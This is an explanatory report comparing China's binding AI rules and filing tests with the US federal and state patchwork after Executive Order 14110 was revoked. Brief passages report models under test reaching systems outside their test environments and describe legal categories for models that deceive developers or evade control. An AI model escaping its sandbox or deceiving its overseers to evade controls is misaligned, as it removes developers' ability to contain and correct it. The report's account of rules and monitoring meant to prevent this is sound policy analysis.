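# China's AI regulation and the US patchwork after the repeal of Executive Order 14110

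## US federal AI policy since Executive Order 14110

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence, and politicians, executives and scholars disagree about which regulates it more strictly. The comparison is difficult because the two systems have little in common.

China regulates AI through several national rules that bind companies, rather than a single AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, administers most of them. Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a provider must submit the service and a safety assessment to the CAC, a procedure known as filing.

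The United States has no general federal AI law. States have passed their own AI laws, leaving companies with a patchwork of rules that differ from state to state. Federal policy has come mostly from presidents, and it changed direction in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. Since then the federal government has worked more on stopping state rules than on writing federal ones, although in 2026 it also began to seek voluntary safety commitments from the largest AI companies.

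### Statutes, executive orders and preemption

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It can bind companies directly, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. It reaches private companies only where a statute has already given the president or an agency some power over them.

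Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so through a rule that Congress has authorized it to make. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, which is why the Trump administration has repeatedly asked Congress for help.

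Preemption also varies in strength. A federal law may set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more than Congress does, or a floor, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines on testing. Section 4.2 contained the reporting duties for AI developers. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for the national defense.

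Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to develop them (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security. Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, as well as what safety measures they had taken and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model.

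The order left the testing standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Until NIST produced them, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. On this wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

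Until Commerce issued a more precise definition, the order's duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Although the order has been repealed, a bill now before Congress uses the 10^26 threshold again.

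Section 4.2 did not require developers to get a license or approval. A developer that filed its reports could train and release a model without waiting for a government response, while a Chinese provider must complete its filing before launch.

The Commerce Department tried to make the reporting duty a permanent regulation. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the information was vital for ensuring that the technology could withstand cyberattacks and that foreign adversaries were unlikely to misuse it. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the draft of September 11, 2024 would have required quarterly reports covering a company's plans for the next six months. It kept the 10^26 threshold for models and narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits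 per second. Biden left office four months after the proposal, and the rule appears never to have become final.

### The revocation and what replaced it

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order lists 78 actions of the previous administration, of which Executive Order 14110 is the 59th, and gives no reason specific to AI.

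The revocation ended the instruction that Commerce collect reports from AI developers, which had been the main federal requirement that they disclose what they were training. It did not automatically undo everything agencies had already done under Biden's order. Section 3 of the revoking order directed two White House officials to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them. In March 2025, Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. A 2015 order had declared that emergency, and Biden's order had built on it. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, which is a statute, or any state law.

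The repeal of Executive Order 14110 removed less law than one might expect. The order had been in force for under fifteen months, its central reporting rule was still a proposal, and it had never given the government the power to stop a model.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. It called for an action plan within 180 days and a second review of actions taken under Biden's order, to find any that hindered that policy.

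America's AI Action Plan, which the administration published on July 23, 2025, treats regulation largely as an obstacle. Agencies were to find and remove federal rules that hinder AI, and the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, was to revisit Biden-era investigations that might burden innovation. But the plan also assigned a Commerce Department center to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, for national security risks.

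The plan was cautious about state AI rules compared with the fight over them that followed. Federal agencies were to consider a state's regulatory climate when they awarded AI-related money, and to limit funding where state rules might undermine its purpose. The plan also left room for states to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it did not define which laws would count as prudent and which as burdensome.

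### The fight over preemption

By then Congress had rejected a much blunter measure, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The House had passed it on May 22 in its version of the 2025 budget bill. The moratorium came with no federal rules to replace the state laws. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

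Senate procedure restricts budget bills to provisions that bear on federal money, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding. A group of Republican governors also opposed the provision and urged the Senate majority leader to drop it in a letter on June 27, 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then withdrew her support and moved to strike the moratorium entirely. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

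The question was less settled than that count suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise collapsed, and in November Republican leaders tried again to pass preemption through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly backed the attempt, but it failed in early December, when House leaders conceded that the bill would go ahead without preemption.

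Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot cancel state laws, so this one targeted them indirectly. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make the states on that list ineligible for part of the remaining money in a $42 billion federal broadband program. In the order, Trump criticizes Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination by name.

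The White House text (2025) also gave tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to issue a policy statement on how the ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The theory is that a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful outputs is forcing the developer to deceive consumers, so federal law overrides the state law. The deadline fell in March 2026, and the FTC published a proposed statement in July. Even a final statement would only set out the agency's reading of the law, and courts could disagree.

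The order also called for a recommendation to Congress, which the White House issued in March 2026 as its National Policy Framework for AI. The framework proposed that Congress override state laws that unduly burden AI but leave in place states' general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists support for creators, free speech and worker training among the framework's other subjects. Like the orders before it, the framework had no legal force.

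### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that it would have frozen state laws for three years and, in exchange, forced the most powerful AI companies to open up their models. The freeze covered model development. According to Trahan's office, as cited in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would have overridden a California law requiring companies to disclose summaries of their training data.

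The draft had little support outside the political center. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within a week, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between those who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the plan.

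Obernolte and Trahan followed with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that it was introduced on July 23 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, California Democrat Scott Peters, described the bill as a uniform standard in place of a fifty-state patchwork.

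The bill is about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The duties grow with the size of the developer:

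| Who is covered | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| Any developer of a model above 10^26 training operations | A public report on each new model's capabilities and risks; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Also above $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A published safety framework, an annual independent audit and registration with Commerce |
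| Also above $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuous assessment by an outside verifier that holds a government license |

The annual audit would check whether a company complies with its own framework, within minimum requirements that Commerce sets. The licensed verifier would have the harder task of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full written finding. Violating such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for most other violations.

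This goes well beyond Biden's order, which required no audits and created no power to stop anything. It falls short of licensing models, because a developer could release one without prior permission.

In return, section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets, although all three predate the bill, which refers to "new" obligations. The restriction is narrow. Much of the patchwork would remain because states would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors, and their rules for the businesses and people who use AI.

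As of early September, LegiScan showed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed guardrails on AI and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. She now favors floor preemption, a considerable change from section 9 of her own bill. Under a federal floor, California could keep any rule stricter than the national one. Companies would get a common minimum, but not the single rulebook that has been the main business argument for preemption.

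No federal statute had preempted state AI laws by early December. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, and a bill from the new Congress would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard could follow. That seems fair. Both parties now have members who want national rules, and the open disagreement is over how much the states must give up for them.

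### The voluntary measures of 2026

While Congress argued, the administration moved back toward examining frontier models, this time with developers' agreement. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to let the government examine new systems for up to 30 days before giving them to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers may decline, and the order creates no license or clearance requirement.

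Biden's order selected models by the computing power used to train them. Under the 2026 order, agencies instead use a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. This could catch a dangerous model trained with little computing power, but because the test is classified, outsiders cannot tell which models qualify. The 2026 order gave agencies until August 1 to define "covered frontier model" and design the review. In September, a coalition was still pressing the White House to release its framework, arguing that members of Congress needed full access to it while they wrote their own rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

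The Congressional Research Service raises other concerns, including that major developers might not take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, toward security against cyberattacks and other outside threats.

Although review is voluntary, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the same analysis. The possibility of such an order gives companies a reason to cooperate with a review they could legally refuse. The FRONTIER Act would create a single legal process for federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, with deadlines, a hearing and court review.

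On September 29, 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The six were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes his AI business xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

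- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

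The passage on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord set no dates. The dates came on December 3, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027.

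The companies commit less firmly to the board review. Each "will aim to" have its independent committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies set their own internal standards, and each auditor reports to the company's own board, whereas the FRONTIER Act would send audit reports to the government and publish them with redactions. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

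## The case that China regulates AI more strictly

China's filing requirement for public chatbots has been legally binding since August 2023, unlike the American pledges. Those who consider China the stricter regulator base their case on requirements like this one.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, argues most directly that China regulates AI more strictly in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026). He counts more than half a dozen binding national AI rules in China and considers them far more burdensome than Trump's June 2026 order or any other American proposal then under serious consideration. His main evidence is that China requires training data and models to be vetted before release.

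Sheehan published his piece on June 3, 2026, seven weeks before the FRONTIER Act reached Congress. The bill is stricter than the order he discussed, but it would cover only very large models, while China's filing requirement has no size threshold.

In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an article for The Conversation, Madeline Carr (2026) responds to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then regulating, and eventually seeking agreements with China. Carr objects that this treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that the US and its allies have yet to build. She points out that China already has safety assessments, filing, technical standards and government oversight.

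Carr concedes that the Chinese mechanisms differ from Amodei's embedded evaluators and claims only that they perform some of the same functions. She also counts the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 of September 2026, although it is guidance. Her article establishes that China has rules where Washington has mostly proposals, but not how much those rules require of a company, which has to be determined from their texts.

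### The rules since 2022

China has regulated AI through a series of narrow rules, each reusing tools from earlier ones. Sheehan reports that the government's catchphrase for this approach is "small, fast, flexible". According to an earlier Carnegie Endowment analysis (2023), controlling information was a central goal of the first three rules, though they also covered prices, working conditions and many other matters.

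China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022, and are available in English as Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). They cover social media feeds, search rankings and software that assigns jobs to workers. Platforms must let users switch off personalized recommendations, and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. They must also protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs are assigned by an algorithm, and promote "mainstream value orientations". The rules also created the algorithm filing system.

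Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. According to Carr's summary, companies that offer tools that generate text, images, audio or video must verify their users' identities, keep records and identify synthetic material that people could mistake for the real thing.

The most important rules are the measures on generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, according to AGORA's English version of the text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers are responsible for what their services generate. They must use training data from lawful sources, take steps against discrimination and protect users' personal information. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

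The final measures were milder than the April 2023 draft. The draft would have required training data and a model's outputs to be "true and accurate", which the Carnegie analysis called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. The final version requires only effective steps to make both more accurate.

Since September 1, 2025, China has required providers to label AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden label in the file. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label and warn users about material that appears to come from AI.

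The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, was passed by the national legislature, while the rules above come from the CAC and other government departments. Its new article on AI mostly states a policy of state support for research and computing power and closer monitoring of risks, and it matters less to companies than the law's higher fines.

Ten government departments issued measures on ethics review in spring 2026, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). Organizations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk projects need a further expert review.

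The newest rules cover AI companions, services that imitate a human personality and offer users continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the CAC's draft, published in late 2025, left unclear whether the rules would apply only to companion apps or to virtually all chatbots. The final version, which the CAC and four other agencies issued on April 10, 2026, is narrow. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research among the exclusions. The rules took effect on July 15 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

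Providers of companion services may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and need a guardian's consent before offering any other companion service to a child under 14. If a user shows signs of addiction, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

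A commentary in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, contrasts this national rule with fragmented US state laws that focus on child protection and suicide prevention. It recommends that the US treat emotional dependency as a risk for users of all ages.

The companion rules bring the total to seven, in line with Sheehan's figure.

### Penalties

The fines in the AI rules themselves are small. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a company that refuses to correct certain violations, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The companion rules have the same range for most serious cases, and allow up to 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The 2023 generative AI measures contain no fines of their own. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) points out that the authorities removed the fines that were in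 the draft.

The 2023 measures refer to general statutes that allow larger fines. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, a company that fails to remove banned content can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are especially serious. The previous maximum was 500,000 yuan. For grave violations of the Personal Information Protection Law, the maximum fine is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

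For many companies, losing the service is a greater threat than a fine. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the 2023 measures if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) warns that the CAC may also take down services that have not completed filing, especially those with many users or illegal content. By July 2026 a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Criminal law also applies, and Yin and colleagues mention the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic content it generated.

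### How a chatbot gets through filing

The 2023 measures do not apply to a company that builds a chatbot and uses it only for research or internal work. A company that offers its chatbot to the mainland public must file if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly that it could influence public opinion or move people to act together. The measures do not define the phrase further, but it would be hard to argue that it excludes a general-purpose chatbot that will answer questions about politics.

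The company first assesses the safety of its own service. It tests its training data and the chatbot's answers, documents its safeguards and records the results.

The company must then make two filings. One is the algorithm filing, which goes to the central CAC and includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's self-assessment. Under the 2022 rules, a provider must submit it no later than ten working days after launch. Regulators then have 30 working days to accept the filing if it is complete or explain what is missing. By itself, this procedure is closer to registration than to licensing.

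The generative AI filing is the more demanding of the two. A company applies through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC completes the filing. Yin and colleagues explain that the two filings together require companies to disclose the core of a public AI system, including its technical documentation, risk management, human oversight, content moderation and tests for accuracy and cybersecurity. They add that regulators are more cautious about products that rely on foreign software or infrastructure. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

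The 2023 measures require a safety assessment and an algorithm filing, and regulators developed the separate generative AI filing while implementing the measures. The text does not call this procedure a license, but in practice companies have had to wait for an answer. Sheehan describes some that, in the early period, waited several months to learn whether regulators would approve their models, and others that gave up on generative AI because of the requirements.

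A company whose app directly calls somebody else's filed model, for example through an API (an interface between programs), only has to register the app with the local CAC office and does not need a national filing. Once an app is online, its provider must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

The number of filed services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025. Of these, 446 completed filing that year, which leaves 302 at the end of 2024. The total reached 988 by June 30, 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of November 20, gives the latest official counts. By October 31, 1,245 services had completed filing and local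 offices had registered 955 apps, up from 435 at the end of 2025.

These figures show that filing reaches far beyond a few leading laboratories. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to pass, because the CAC counts only services that completed filing and leaves out applicants that failed, withdrew or are still waiting. The rapid growth could also mean that companies and officials have become better at the procedure.

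### What the chatbot must pass

The detailed tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the many organizations that helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information. The risks include "Incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system" and "Endangerment of the physical or mental health of another".

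Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, the company must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks, it may not use the source. It repeats the check after collection, then filters all the data that remains. The main numerical tests are:

| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
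|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | A random sample | At most 5 percent illegal or unhealthy |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data of each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| The model's answers | A bank of 2,000 questions, from which testers draw a sample | At least 90 percent free of all 31 risks |

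The question bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the others. The company must update it every month. The 90 percent mark applies to the model's original output, so a company cannot meet it by filtering out bad answers before users see them.

A model that refused every sensitive question would do well on that test, so the standard also tests refusals. The company needs at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering the same 17 risks. It needs another 500 that the model must not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. The February 2024 technical document on which the standard is based required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. A chatbot therefore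 has to give acceptable answers to ordinary questions about China rather than avoid politics altogether.

After launch, providers must have staff monitor the service and must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. Biden's order, by comparison, set no minimum test scores.

### How a recommended standard binds

The standard is formally only a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

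For a company that must file, the standard's main tests are close to compulsory, whatever their formal status. The 2023 measures require a safety assessment but do not specify any tests. The standard supplies them, and its introduction gives filing, registration and testing as intended uses. A company that ignored the standard would have to convince officials in some other way that its chatbot was safe, and could not properly launch until it did. Sheehan describes the 90 percent mark as one that models must meet.

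CSET's doubt about enforcement is harder to answer, particularly for training data. Officials can question a chatbot and count the bad answers, but they cannot easily establish that a developer got consent from everyone whose personal information appears in its data, as the standard requires. For data that a company collected itself, the suggested check covers at least 1,000 items, a very small sample of the data behind a large model. The assessor looks for collection records, then examines 100 of the items for material whose owners had prohibited its collection.

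The evidence that China is strict is also weaker for what happens after a chatbot launches than for the launch itself. After an important update, the standard calls for a new assessment, which the company again does itself. A provider must also amend its filing when the filed information changes, but the CAC recorded only one such change in September and October 2026, against 133 new filings. Companies may be replacing models more often than the filings show.

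## The case that American state laws are the heavier burden

Once a chatbot has completed filing in China, one set of national rules governs it across the mainland. An American developer must follow the laws of each state where it does business. Several executives and officials argue that this puts American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

In November 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, he argued that rules under consideration in American states could result in "50 new regulations", while Beijing was subsidizing energy for companies that ran Chinese chips. Later that day he softened the prediction and said China was "nanoseconds" behind America. In December, he met Trump and members of Congress and warned that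 "State-by-state AI regulation would drag this industry into a halt", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. Earlier in 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had also responded to state efforts to regulate AI and challenge new data centers by worrying that "fear could overtake opportunity", according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*.

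Neither man compared what the two countries' rules require; Huang compared possible state laws with an energy subsidy. He also had a commercial interest in Washington, and on the same visit he argued against a bill that would have made Nvidia give American buyers priority before selling advanced chips abroad.

James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt, who advise on regulatory risk at the law firm Dentons, made a fuller argument in a January 2026 commentary for Fortune. States define terms such as "high-risk systems" and "consequential decisions" differently, so a company must analyze the same product several times, and it must satisfy every state if it sells nationally. Much of this work costs a three-person startup as much as it costs a thousand-person company, so the laws hurt startups most and protect the large companies they were meant to restrain. Chinese competitors work under a single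 national framework.

The two authors concede that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation", but they see an advantage in its rules being the same nationwide. Huang's point about subsidies also implies that Beijing wants its AI companies to grow, which fits the policy of state support in China's amended Cybersecurity Law. One can therefore accept that China's rules are stricter and still argue that fifty sets of milder rules are a heavier burden. Whether they are depends on what the state laws require and how much they differ.

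### Colorado's law on automated decisions

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 was the broadest state AI law, and the one Trump criticized by name in his December 2025 order. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning any AI system that makes, "or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", such as who gets a job or a loan (quoted in JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the act required both developers and deployers, the businesses that use the systems, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

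The Colorado act would have required risk management programs, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). A developer that discovered its system had probably caused discrimination would have had 90 days to notify the state attorney general. Each violation could have cost $20,000.

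None of these duties took effect. The legislature first postponed them from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On April 9, Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing among other things that the act unconstitutionally regulated commerce outside Colorado. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex but exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. Three days later, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

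On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) describes it as decidedly narrower, without the risk programs, impact assessments or duty of reasonable care. The new act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for many insurers and health providers.

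Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an employer that uses software to rank job applicants, for example, must tell them beforehand, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it then rejects somebody and the ranking materially influenced the decision, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected and can ask for a human review, which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the software's answer.

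The software's developer must give the employer documentation, including the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. Developers of general chatbots are largely exempt from these duties because the act excludes a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. Chatbot companies will have to comply with a separate Colorado law that also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, that law requires them to estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI, adopt a protocol for suicide and self-harm, and report to the state each year.

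Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if he thinks a fix is possible. The legislature assumed the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee in the first budget year and set aside $46,190.

The burden could still grow. According to Byte Back, the attorney general's draft rules of August 11 would extend obligations to companies in the middle of the supply chain and specify what a meaningful human review requires. xAI's suit against the repealed act was still pending in October, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could delay the new act. But the new act omits the duty to prevent unintentional discrimination and the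 diversity exemption that the Justice Department objected to.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

California's main AI safety law deals with catastrophic risk. The legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Mills, it would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a means of shutting a model down. The bill set its thresholds for coverage at 10^26 training operations and a development cost of $100 million.

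Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a bill-tracking page, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must:

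- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model
- send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened, which narrows the reporting duty. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

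SB 53 also forbids retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audit. A large developer must explain its approach to outside assessments but does not have to commission one. The law sets no standard that a model must pass, whereas China's filing tests have fixed pass marks. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework.

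The law added few requirements for the leading companies. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, although their reporting was inconsistent.

### New York and Illinois

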